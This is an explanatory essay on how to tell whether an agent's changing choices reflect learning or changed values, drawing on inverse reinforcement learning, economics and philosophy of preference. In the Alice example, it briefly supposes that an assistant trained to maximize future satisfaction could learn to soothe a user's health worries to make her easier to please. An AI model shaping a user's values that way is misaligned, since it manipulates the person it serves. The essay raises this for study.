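# Telling a learning agent apart from one whose values are changing

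## Two explanations for a change in behavior

An agent is anything that picks actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its choices can change because it is getting better at pursuing something it has wanted all along, or because it has come to want something else. Machine learning researchers, economists, psychologists and philosophers have all faced the problem of telling these two explanations apart, often with little more than a record of the agent's choices.

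A woman uses an AI assistant at work. For months, when she asked why a spreadsheet formula had failed, she read the full page it wrote back. Now she stops it after a few lines. She may have learned that the first few lines always contained the fix and the rest was of little use to her. Or she may have once wanted to understand spreadsheets and no longer does. The assistant's log looks the same in either case.

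*PAIR* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the behavior of users instead of an agent. This two-week field study of 19 people who talked regularly to an AI companion reports that the users' messages got shorter. From interviews, it attributes the change to deliberate adaptation by some users and to others pulling back. One participant could not say whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it, so asking the person does not always settle which explanation is right.

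### Reward, belief, skill and policy

*Reward*, which economists call utility, is the function that scores outcomes for the agent. Here it means what the woman values, not a signal she receives, such as points or praise. Her *beliefs* are her estimates of what each action will lead to. Her *skill* is how well she can bring about the outcome she wants. With practice, she asks sharper questions and gets more out of the same three lines. Her *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that she uses to pick an action in each situation. The log contains only traces of her policy, so an analyst has to infer her reward, beliefs and skill.

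People do not always take their best option, so the analyst also needs a choice rule that allows for mistakes. The usual rule is *softmax choice*, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. People following this rule pick options with higher estimated values more often, but not every time.

In symbols, let $s$ be the situation, $a$ an action and $o$ an outcome. At time $t$ she has a reward $R_t(o)$ and a belief $b_t(o \mid s,a)$, the probability she gives to outcome $o$ if she does $a$ in $s$. Her estimate of what an action is worth is then

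$$\hat{Q}_t(s,a) = \sum_o b_t(o \mid s,a)\, R_t(o)$$

and her policy is

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \hat{Q}_t(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, \hat{Q}_t(s,a')\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely her choices follow her estimates. At zero she picks at random, and as it grows she almost always takes whatever she rates highest. (Where actions have consequences many steps later, $\hat{Q}_t$ also counts the later rewards.)

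Under *fixed-reward learning*, the reward is constant and $b_t$ changes. Skill also enters mostly through $b_t$, because what an action yields depends partly on how well she performs it, though practice may also raise $\beta$ by reducing slips. Under *value change*, the beliefs are constant and $R_t$ changes; if it changes gradually, this is usually called reward drift. Beliefs and reward can also change at the same time.

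Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) formalize fixed-reward learning in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their learner has a true reward $R^*$ that never changes and an estimate of it that does, and it chooses by applying softmax to the estimate. Learning means that the gap between the two shrinks, in the sense that its sum over $T$ steps grows more slowly than $T$. Their example is a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. In this model, she preferred thrillers from the start but had to discover that she did. They also point out that softmax is not a model of learning. If the estimates and $\beta$ stay fixed, so do the probabilities of each choice, so softmax alone cannot produce a lasting trend in behavior.

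*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the other explanation by replacing the single reward with a family of rewards, $R_\theta$. Here $\theta$ can shift over time, and an AI system's actions can shift it, so the same event can score well under one $\theta$ and badly under another. In this paper, $\theta$ covers everything that affects how a person evaluates an event, including beliefs and emotions. Some of what would be written as a changed reward in this notation therefore counts as learning under the definitions above.

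An example with invented numbers shows how little we may be able to learn from the log. Suppose that a working fix is worth 6 to the woman, understanding why it works is worth 3, each minute of reading subtracts 1, and $\beta$ is 1. A long answer takes five minutes to read, and she is sure it will give her both the fix and the understanding. Stopping early takes one minute and gives her no understanding, and in spring she thinks the short version has a two-in-three chance of containing the fix.

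| | Her odds that the short version holds the fix | Worth of understanding | Value of reading on | Value of stopping | Chance she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Autumn, if she learned | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 73% |
| Autumn, if her values changed | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 73% |
| Autumn, if half of each | 5/6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 73% |

With two options, softmax depends only on the difference between their values, and that difference changes from −1 to +1 in all three autumns. The match is partly due to the numbers chosen, but exact matches can also occur across whole records of choices.

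### Working backward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward and a program learns by trial and error to earn it. That works for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. It is much less clear what reward to write down for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work. So researchers record someone doing the task and search for a reward under which those actions would have made sense. A machine that has the reward can work out what to do in situations the person never faced, which it couldn't do with only a copy of the actions. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved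 route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists use much the same method, which they call dynamic discrete choice, typically to predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

The method usually assumes that the person is roughly competent and that her reward is constant. Researchers have loosened the first assumption to allow for mistaken or short-sighted people, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in the work they review, the policy still stays fixed over time. If the person learns or her values change, the analyst therefore reaches a wrong conclusion. Suppose the woman's log holds as many spring choices as autumn ones. She stops half the time overall, so an analyst who assumes one constant policy concludes that reading on and stopping are worth the same to her. If she was learning, and the analyst assumes she knew all along that the short version works, the calculated value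 of understanding is 4, when it was 3 throughout. If her values changed instead, and the short version does fail one time in three, the calculated value is 2, which she held in neither season.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used a simulation to measure how much mistaking a learner for an expert harms reward inference. The learner moved around a five-by-five grid with one hole and two rewarding squares. The observer considered 25 candidate rewards, each starting at a probability of 4 percent. After 181 runs, an observer who made this mistake had barely raised the probability of the true reward above 4 percent. The error was worst in the early runs, which supports the common practice of letting human demonstrators rehearse before recording starts.

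They also found, more encouragingly, that an observer who models the learning can sometimes infer more about preferences from a learner than from an expert. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with even odds. An expert knows the buttons are equivalent, so her presses don't show which fruit she likes. A learner who gets a banana and likes it will tend to press the same button again, which reveals her preference. These results come from simulated learners whose learning rule the researchers wrote themselves, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn in a similar way.

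Methods exist for each kind of change on its own. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, recover a single reward from the series of policies an agent passes through as it improves, assuming that each update moves in the direction that most increases reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the reward vary over time, with a preference for explanations in which it switches rarely. Neither method tests whether the agent is learning or its values are changing. The first assumes that the agent is learning, and the second will tend to find a changing reward because its model accounts for changes in behavior by varying the reward.

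### What turns on the answer

First, the analyst needs to know which explanation is right to interpret the old data. If the woman was learning, her spring choices are still evidence about what she wants now, provided the analyst allows for what she didn't yet know, but if her values changed, those choices reflect a reward she no longer pursues.

Current AI systems are poor at noticing when a person's preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on six months of simulated conversation for each of 360 users, some of whose preferences changed after life events such as a new job. The models had to choose which of five replies would suit the user today, and the best model got 52.8 percent right. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed, and their wrong answers on those questions matched the outdated preference more often than if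 they had picked among the wrong replies at random. The scores don't measure everyday accuracy, because the users were artificial and the researchers had filtered the questions to be hard. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in inferring the change rather than acting on it.

Discarding old choices at every sign of change would be a mistake too. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after an experience they had planned. After 17.5 percent of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, which ignores smaller shifts, the old ratings were still usable after most events. Even when a rating did move, the person's values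 may not have changed. Someone who tries pottery and rates it higher afterward may have found out that she liked it all along.

The two explanations also imply different future behavior. A learner's choices should settle as her beliefs approach the truth, while a drifting reward has no such point at which to settle. The explanations also lead to different behavior when conditions change. Suppose the woman moves on to harder problems and knows that the first lines now contain the fix only two times in three. If she had been learning, she goes back to stopping 27 percent of the time, but if her values had changed, she still stops 73 percent of the time.

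The two explanations also have different implications for whether help should aim beyond the present choice. If she was learning, she spent the spring reading pages that were worth less to her, by her own values, than stopping would have been. An assistant that told her so would have served her better than one that kept supplying what she accepted. If her values changed and her beliefs were accurate throughout, there was no such error to correct in either season.

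Carroll and colleagues describe a harder version. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If she has learned that her diet never caused her health problems, the new request serves the same goal as the old one. If she has stopped caring about her health, the two requests conflict, and how the assistant should respond is a separate question from what caused the change. The assistant may also have helped cause the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about health, because she is easier to please when she is less worried.

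### Other causes to exclude first

Many changes in behavior involve neither learning nor new values. The most common cause is probably a change of circumstances. In the notation above, $s$ has changed and the policy has not. She always skimmed when a deadline was close, and now there are more deadlines. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants remember users' preferences about interaction, draws on earlier research in which information overload depends on the person, the task and the information together. A longer answer can therefore become too long even if the reader hasn't changed. Changes of circumstance are easy to confuse with changes of values. In one *HorizonBench* example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks instead. The benchmark counts this as a new preference, but someone whose tastes were the same and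 who was just busier might behave identically.

The options may also have changed. If an update makes the assistant's answers more padded, she may stop reading them for that reason alone. An analyst should compare her behavior on the same kind of question, under the same time pressure, and with the same version of the assistant.

Noise is another possible explanation. Someone who stops 27 percent of the time on average will, by luck, stop five or more times in about one in ten runs of ten choices. This apparent luck may have reasons behind it. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually interpret the randomness in softmax as passing considerations that the person sees and the observer doesn't, whereas one early branch of inverse reinforcement learning treats it as error. Under either interpretation, the remedy is to wait for more choices. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which examined how users'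 interests evolve in real engagement data, recommends treating a short burst of new behavior as a passing episode unless later evidence reinforces it. Such bursts made up 1 percent of the 1,554 trajectories it analyzed, but its researchers had selected sustained trajectories, so the figure doesn't show how common one-off behavior is in general.

Fatigue and other short-lived states can produce a real but temporary pattern. A tired reader gives up sooner, but a weekend's rest should undo that. What a person has just been doing can also affect their behavior. In the laboratory experiments of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had just shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers acknowledged that this might be a recency effect rather than a durable shift, because the choice came straight after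 the conversation, and they ran a month-long study to find out.

An analyst should also check that the behavior means what it seems to mean. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), some participants reported scanning an AI system's longer answers for the relevant parts. Asked about length, they tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. That round of the study had just 11 participants, but an analyst who looked only at how they read might have shortened the answers and made the system worse for them.

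## Deciding what counts as a change of value

In one version of the spreadsheet example, the worth of understanding fell from 3 to 1, which counted as a change in the woman's values. That assumed she wanted understanding for its own sake. Suppose she wanted it only to avoid having to ask again, and by autumn she had found that asking again takes ten seconds. Understanding is then worth less to her because of what she learned, but her reward has not changed.

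A *basic preference* is a preference for something for its own sake. A *derived preference* follows from basic preferences and beliefs, so new beliefs can overturn it without changing the basic ones. An analyst therefore has to decide which preferences are basic before saying whether a change in behavior is learning or value change.

A man who has bought butter for years reads that margarine is better for his heart and switches. His purchases fit two explanations. If health is the basic good, he still wants what he wanted before and has a new belief about which spread provides it. If taste is the basic good, he learned nothing relevant from the article, because he has eaten both spreads for years, so how much he likes them must have changed.

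Most goods raise this problem, because people rarely want them for their own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

One way to find a basic preference is to keep asking why. A man might want margarine for his health, want health so that he can keep hiking, and simply like hiking. Another man might hike only for his health. Some preferences are both basic and derived, as when someone values health for itself and because it lets him hike.

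The timing of a change is a poor guide. Someone who loves parties may lose all taste for company after a letter tells her that a friend has died. She learned something, but nothing about parties, and the news changed what she wants without giving her a reason to want it less. (Some experiences both inform people and change them, which makes them harder still to classify.)

### Tastes that never change

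Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. On their view, economists should look to changes in prices or incomes to explain a change in behavior, never to a change in taste.

This is more plausible than it sounds because they use "price" very broadly. In their model, households use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as health or prestige. Basic tastes are for these products, and each product has a "shadow price", which is the value of what the household gives up to produce a little more of it.

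Their main example is a person who listens to more good music the more she has heard. She wants music appreciation, $M$, and produces it from listening time $t$ and a stock of skill $S$, which they call consumption capital. In period $j$,

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

where $E_j$ is her education and other relevant training. Past appreciation raises her skill, and skill makes each hour of listening more productive. The shadow price of appreciation is

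$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

where $w$ is her hourly wage, $MP_j$ is the extra appreciation she gets from another hour, and $A_j$ is the value of the time she will save later because listening now builds skill. As her skill grows, $MP_j$ rises and the price tends to fall, at least while she is young. She consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more of anything that gets cheaper.

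Whether she also spends more hours listening depends on how strongly she responds to the price. As an invented example that leaves out $A_j$, suppose an hour yields one unit of appreciation per unit of skill. If her demand has an elasticity of 2, doubling her skill halves the price and makes her consume four times as much appreciation, which takes twice the hours.

Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction with the same model in reverse. The user wants euphoria, but each use reduces his capacity to produce it, so the same amount of euphoria takes more heroin. He consumes less euphoria as a result, but if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, he uses more heroin.

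| | Elasticity of demand | Hours or doses per week | Appreciation or euphoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 2 | 2 |
| Skill doubles | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Capacity halves | 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Skill is constant, but the person wants twice as much at every price | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row the listener's taste changes, but the hours match those of the listener whose skill doubled, so an analyst who sees only hours can't tell the two listeners apart.

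Stigler and Becker predict that a tax should reduce use of a good a lot where consumption builds the capacity to enjoy it, as with music, and only a little where consumption destroys that capacity, as with heroin. But they also suggest using the elasticity of demand to decide which kind an addiction is. When use grows, they can conclude that capacity was growing if demand is elastic, and shrinking if demand is inelastic. Either result is consistent with stable tastes, so testing the account requires separate evidence about capacity, such as whether practiced listeners notice more in a piece or whether the same dose has less effect.

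That evidence is often hard to get or interpret. *Demand*, a survey of research on cultural consumption, reports Italian data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly keep to popular music. Musical skill would explain this difference, but so would a tendency for people with broad tastes to take up an instrument.

A commentary in Mises Daily, published by a free-market think tank, objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition. Stigler and Becker partly concede this, writing that their thesis can't be proved directly and is in one sense trivial, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The objection seems fair against the general thesis but weaker against a particular model whose author has said how to measure the skill.

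Stigler and Becker argue that an advertisement changes a buyer's belief about how much of something, such as prestige, he will get from the product. They were replying to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that advertisers create desires. The buyer's new belief may be false, so the change is hardly learning in the sense of getting better at something, but his reward hasn't changed.

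Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed this approach into a theory of rational addiction in 1988. In their theory, past consumption builds up a stock that makes present consumption more attractive, and the person takes this into account when she plans. Her cravings grow, but her utility function stays the same. The theory implies that a smoker who hears of a tax rise planned for next year should start cutting down now. Stigler and Becker had already argued that people who foresee the harm will use less heroin when young, or never start. They also argued that someone who foresees the harm accurately and uses heroin anyway is better off than if others had stopped him. Both arguments depend heavily on foresight. If the user didn't know how the drug would affect him, his first choices were mistakes and are poor evidence of what he wanted.

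### The case that basic preferences change

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009; working paper 2008), the philosopher Richard Bradley tests how far fixed tastes can explain changes in preference. He compares models that let progressively more of the agent's mind change.

In the strictest model, classical conditioning, only information changes. The man becomes certain of some fact about margarine, and his preference between the spreads changes as a result. Jeffrey conditioning also covers uncertain evidence. Suppose the man thinks margarine is healthier with probability 0.9 if a certain study is sound and 0.4 if it isn't. After half-hearing a radio discussion, he raises his probability that the study is sound from 0.3 to 0.7. His probability that margarine is healthier then rises from 0.55 to 0.75, even though he hasn't become certain of anything. Bradley's third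 model, generalized conditioning, lets basic desires change too, so the man can simply come to care more about his health.

Generalized conditioning can describe everything the stricter models can, so its greater generality is not evidence that basic desires change. Bradley replies to Stigler and Becker that the beliefs an economist must invent to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. This is a good reply to the charge that changing tastes are a lazy explanation, but both sides still need evidence.

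His model also doesn't explain why a desire changes. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) describes it as a model of how a person keeps her preferences consistent once some of them change, and criticizes it for being unrealistic and neglecting an important mechanism of change. An analyst can use the model to work out what follows from the man's new concern for health, but not to predict when he will acquire it.

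Some of the evidence that basic preferences change comes from outside the record of choices. Heavy heroin use and growing up both affect the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if neither ever altered a basic one. This argument won't persuade economists who use "preference" only as shorthand for patterns of choice. They think there is no further fact about what a person wants, and that the better model is the more useful one.

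*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) models how a preference can change without new information. A person considers only the properties of her options that are "motivationally salient" to her at the time. She has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, and she prefers the option whose salient properties rank higher. In one example, a man chooses food for its rich taste until he has gallstones, and then considers only whether it is healthy.

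Suppose the butter buyer has always known that butter is tasty and margarine is healthy. He ranks a healthy spread above a tasty one, and a tasty one above one that is neither. While only taste is salient to him, he buys butter. Once health becomes salient, he buys margarine whether or not he still thinks about taste, though he has learned nothing new about either spread.

This can be read as a change of value, but Dietrich and List point out that their model also allows another reading. The fixed ranking can itself count as the man's basic preference, which applies to the options as he perceives them. On that reading, his basic preference never changed and he came to see the spreads differently. Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to decide between the readings. The model can't represent him starting to rank taste above health while thinking about both, because that would require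 a change in the ranking, which the model holds fixed.

### Redescribing the outcomes

When someone claims that a basic preference has changed, a defender of stable tastes can almost always name a deeper good that the person wanted all along. Stigler and Becker do this with fashion. People stopped wearing bustles because bustles no longer gave them the social distinction they wanted from clothes. If a woman then stops caring about distinction, the defender can suggest that she really wanted to feel at ease and has learned that distinction doesn't help, and the method sets no limit on how many times he can do this.

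The changing reward of Carroll and colleagues, $R_\theta(o)$, makes the general trick visible. To make it constant, include $\theta$, the person's current way of evaluating things, in the description of the outcome:

$$R^*(o, \theta) = R_\theta(o)$$

"Eating margarine" has become two outcomes, eating it as someone who cares about health and eating it as someone who doesn't. The man's reward function over these finer outcomes, $R^*$, never changes, but his belief about which of them he will get has changed.

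An analyst who describes outcomes in enough detail will classify nearly all value change as a change of belief, while one who describes them coarsely enough will classify all learning as value change. If the analyst counts the purchase itself as the outcome, for example, the man used to value buying butter and now values buying margarine, so everything he learns about his heart shows up as a change in his reward.

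One reply is to limit which descriptions are admissible. Dietrich and List object that if every change of preference is really a change of information, a person must already have beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely distinguished outcomes, and must even have assigned some probability to outcomes that had never occurred to her. This seems a sound reason to reject $R^*$ as a description of a mind, but it doesn't settle exactly which distinctions an analyst should keep. The analyst has to judge what can plausibly matter to a person, and can't do that from the choices alone. The problem also arises outside preference change. Dietrich and List note an argument by the philosopher John Broome that if rationality requires only consistency, it requires hardly anything, because almost any inconsistency disappears if one may redescribe the options freely.

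Another reply is to ask which account predicts new choices. Dietrich and List argue that if people's preferences change only because of new information, they should rarely switch back and forth between the same two preferences, because learning rules possibilities out. They also shouldn't need to guard against their own later choices. Yet a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects to want wine more than sobriety once he is inside.

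These patterns count against simple versions of the stable account, but its defender can explain them. He can say that the man avoids the bar because resisting wine takes unpleasant effort, and that the butter buyer's choices switch with the situation, since the buyer may want different things at a party and at home. No prediction can separate $R_\theta(o)$ from $R^*(o,\theta)$, because with the same $\theta$ at each moment they imply the same choices. Prediction becomes a useful test only after the analyst has limited which descriptions are allowed, so neither reply works without the other.

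Dietrich and List face a similar worry about their own model, which could explain almost anything if salience could vary freely. They show that even one restriction, stated in advance, makes the model testable. If at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort her options into at most eight ranks, because three properties that are each present or absent make eight combinations. Someone who reliably distinguished nine ranks would refute that version of the model.

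### Fixing the description before looking at the data

The practical rule is to list three things before looking at the agent's choices: the outcomes, the features of those outcomes that the reward may depend on, and the facts the agent might not know. A change in behavior counts as learning if a change in what the agent believes about those facts explains it, and as value change if the explanation needs a new weight on one of the listed features.

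For the woman with the spreadsheet, each outcome is the state she is in when she stops reading. Her reward may depend on whether she has a working fix, whether she understands it, and how many minutes she spent. She may not know how often the short version contains the fix. Under these choices, if she comes to care less about understanding the fix, her values have changed. An analyst who thinks the woman wants understanding only to avoid asking again should replace it in the reward with the time she will spend on later questions, and allow that she may not know how long asking again takes.

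The hardest question is whether a person can be ignorant of her own tastes. A film viewer who discovers that she prefers thrillers is learning only if the analyst allows that she could have had this preference without knowing it. But if the analyst allows such ignorance without limit, any new liking could be the discovery of an old one, and learning can't be told apart from a change of value. A reasonable limit is to allow it only for things the person has hardly tried. That would cover a first pottery class, but not the taste of butter to a man who has eaten it for years.

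Sometimes neither kind of change on the list explains the behavior, and the analyst has to revise the description. That is legitimate, but the analyst can't count the choices used to revise the description as evidence for it, and needs to test it on other choices.

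## Checking whether the choice record can settle the question

Once the description is fixed, an analyst can ask whether the available record could favor either explanation. Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to everything the analyst could observe, so no amount of that data can separate them. Learning and value change are observationally equivalent if the record contains only choices. *Identification* means that the data and some stated assumptions leave only one answer, or one class of equivalent answers.

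### One record, two explanations

A man buys coffee twice each working day, from café A or café B. He picks A with a probability of 73 percent in week 1 and 27 percent in week 10. If he follows softmax with $\beta = 1$, he rates A about one unit above B in week 1 and about one unit below B in week 10, because $\log(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1. His values may have changed, so that A really was worth more to him at first. Or A may have been worth about one unit less than B all along, and he overrated it at first.

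| | True gap, A minus B | Gap he estimates | Chance he picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values changed, week 1 | +1 | +1 | 73% |
| Values changed, week 10 | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| He learned, week 1 | −1 | +1 | 73% |
| He learned, week 10 | −1 | −1 | 27% |

Suppose he picks A seven times out of ten in week 1 and three times out of ten in week 10. Under either explanation, the probability of that exact sequence is $0.73^{14} \times 0.27^{6}$, or about 5 in a million. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. An analyst who began by thinking learning twice as likely as value change should therefore still think so, even after a million choices. More choices would only improve the estimates of the 73 and 27 percent.

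The same argument works for any number of options, situations and dates. Take any sequence of policies $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ that gives every action a positive probability, and define

$$U_t(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi_t(a \mid s)$$

Applying softmax to $U_t$ returns $\pi_t$, since $\exp(\beta U_t) = \pi_t$ and the probabilities already add up to one. We can explain the changing policies as value change by treating $U_t$ as the agent's reward at time $t$, which the agent knows. We can also explain them as learning if we choose one fixed reward and treat $U_t$ as the agent's estimate of it, which was mistaken at least part of the time. Both explanations reproduce every policy exactly, so they give every possible record the same probability.

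The one condition on the fixed reward is that the best and worst outcomes must differ by at least as much as the agent's estimates do, because each estimate is an average over outcomes. Suppose a good coffee is worth 2 units more to the man than a bad one. If he gives A a 75 percent chance of a good coffee and B a 25 percent chance, he rates A one unit higher than B. If he later swaps the two percentages, he rates A one unit lower. If a good coffee were worth only half a unit more than a bad one, no beliefs about the coffee could produce a gap of one unit.

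Rawat and Rust warn economists about a version of the same trick, which is to set the reward equal to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This amounts to saying that people like doing whatever they do, so it always fits the observed behavior perfectly, but it generally isn't the true reward.

The record does show that something changed. The man didn't merely become more careful, because a higher $\beta$ could have moved him from 73 percent to 90 but never below 50.

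Even an analyst who is certain that the man learned can't infer his reward from these choices alone. The table lists the true gap as −1 on the assumption that he had the facts right by week 10. If he was still wrong then, the gap could have been zero, or +3. To infer the reward, the analyst also has to assume something about how people learn, and data can contradict some assumptions of that kind.

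### Estimated rewards that differ when nothing has changed

A coffee has few consequences for the next day. When today's action does affect tomorrow's situation, an analyst may be unable to recover the agent's reward, even if the agent is competent and knows exactly what each action leads to.

Such an agent values an action for its immediate reward and for where it leads. With $\beta = 1$,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

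where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount the agent applies to the future. Softmax choices still reveal only the differences between the $Q$ values of actions in the same situation. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts. With ten situations and three actions, the reward, the beliefs about consequences and the discount come to roughly 300 unknown numbers, while a complete description of the policy supplies 20.

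In 2002 the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out how much stays undetermined when the analyst already knows the consequences and the discount. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates their theorem in the language of machine learning. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same softmax policy if and only if there is some function $\Phi$ of the situation, called a potential, such that for every situation and action

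$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping. The term adds the potential $\Phi(s)$ of the current situation and subtracts the discounted potential of the next one. The following step adds that potential back, so over a whole lifetime everything cancels except the potential of the starting situation, which the agent can't affect. $Q(s,a)$ rises by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in $s$, so the differences between actions stay the same.

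This can reverse what an analyst concludes about someone's values. For example, suppose a freelancer wakes up either rested or tired and then decides whether to work or rest that day. Working leaves him tired the next morning, and resting leaves him rested. Here $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the potential is 2 when he is tired and 0 when he is rested.

| | Estimate in spring | Shaping term | Estimate in autumn | Either estimate, with rest set to 0 |
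|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, works | 3 | −1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Rested, rests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tired, works | 1 | +0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Tired, rests | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 |

All three rewards imply that he works on 65 percent of the days when he is rested and rests on 59 percent of the days when he is tired. According to the spring estimate, a tired day off is worth less to him in itself than a tired day at work, and he takes it to be fresh the next day. According to the autumn estimate, he enjoys it for its own sake. He behaved identically in both seasons and may not have changed, but an analyst who compared the two estimates would report that a derived preference for rest had become a basic one.

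An analyst could easily end up with two such estimates, because most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from all those that fit the data (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). Before calling a difference between two estimates a change of values, the analyst should therefore check whether a potential function accounts for it.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing in advance the reward of one action in each situation, called the *anchor action*. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. Once the analyst knows the anchor's reward, they can calculate the value of each situation from the probability that the agent chooses the anchor. The log-odds of the other actions against the anchor then give their $Q$ values, and subtracting the discounted value of the future leaves their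 rewards. If the analyst sets the reward of resting to zero in both seasons, the freelancer's two estimates become identical, as the last column shows.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behavior the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions about new conditions. Both are right, but the warning matters more when comparing dates. Suppose the freelancer comes to enjoy resting when he is tired, so that the reward of resting when tired rises from 0 to 1 in the spring column. Being tired now bothers him less, so he works more often when he is rested, 74 percent of the time. An analyst who holds the reward of rest at zero will find that the reward of working when rested has risen from 1.1 to 2. The analyst will correctly conclude that the freelancer's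 values changed, but will mistake the change for a new enjoyment of working when fresh.

### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of his actions match the actual probabilities, which economists call *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption that economists often rely on because it lets them estimate the beliefs from what actually happened and then solve for the reward. Newer machine learning methods that never model the beliefs explicitly still make this assumption.

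Applying the assumption separately at two dates makes learning look like value change. Suppose that café A serves good coffee 25 percent of the time and café B 75 percent, and that the man learns this by week 10. An analyst who assumes he already knew it in week 1 must conclude that he preferred A then because he liked bad coffee better than good, and that his taste had reversed by week 10.

Most people would reject that conclusion and suspect that he didn't know the cafés yet. They would be relying on their beliefs about people in general, because his choices don't rule out that he liked bad coffee.

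An analyst who knows the reward can also infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Rust and three colleagues. A server wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the direction of each serve what the player believed about his chances. They argue that the players served suboptimally because those beliefs were distorted. This works because the rules of tennis largely determine what a player is trying to do, whereas an analyst studying coffee choices or an AI assistant's user would have to find out what the person wants.

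To infer the reward and the beliefs together, a researcher has to restrict both, for example by assuming that each follows a formula with a few unknown numbers. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify. They also find relatively little work on whether people make suboptimal choices because they can't optimize or because their beliefs are irrational.

### Splitting behavior into a reward and a decision procedure

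So far we have assumed that the man always follows softmax and that only his estimates or his values can vary. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the person's beliefs, skills and biases. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and has to split it into a reward and a planner.

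Without further assumptions, a person's choices are compatible with every reward. For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that turns the reward into the policy, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing that policy. This also holds for behavior that changes over time, because the observer can treat the person's whole history as part of the situation. "A for the first fifty coffees, then mostly B" is then a single policy that never changes.

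Some of these splits are absurd. In one, the man wants nothing and acts as he does anyway. In another, he wants only to do exactly what he does, and does it perfectly. In a third, he wants the opposite of what he seems to want and always chooses the worst way to get it.

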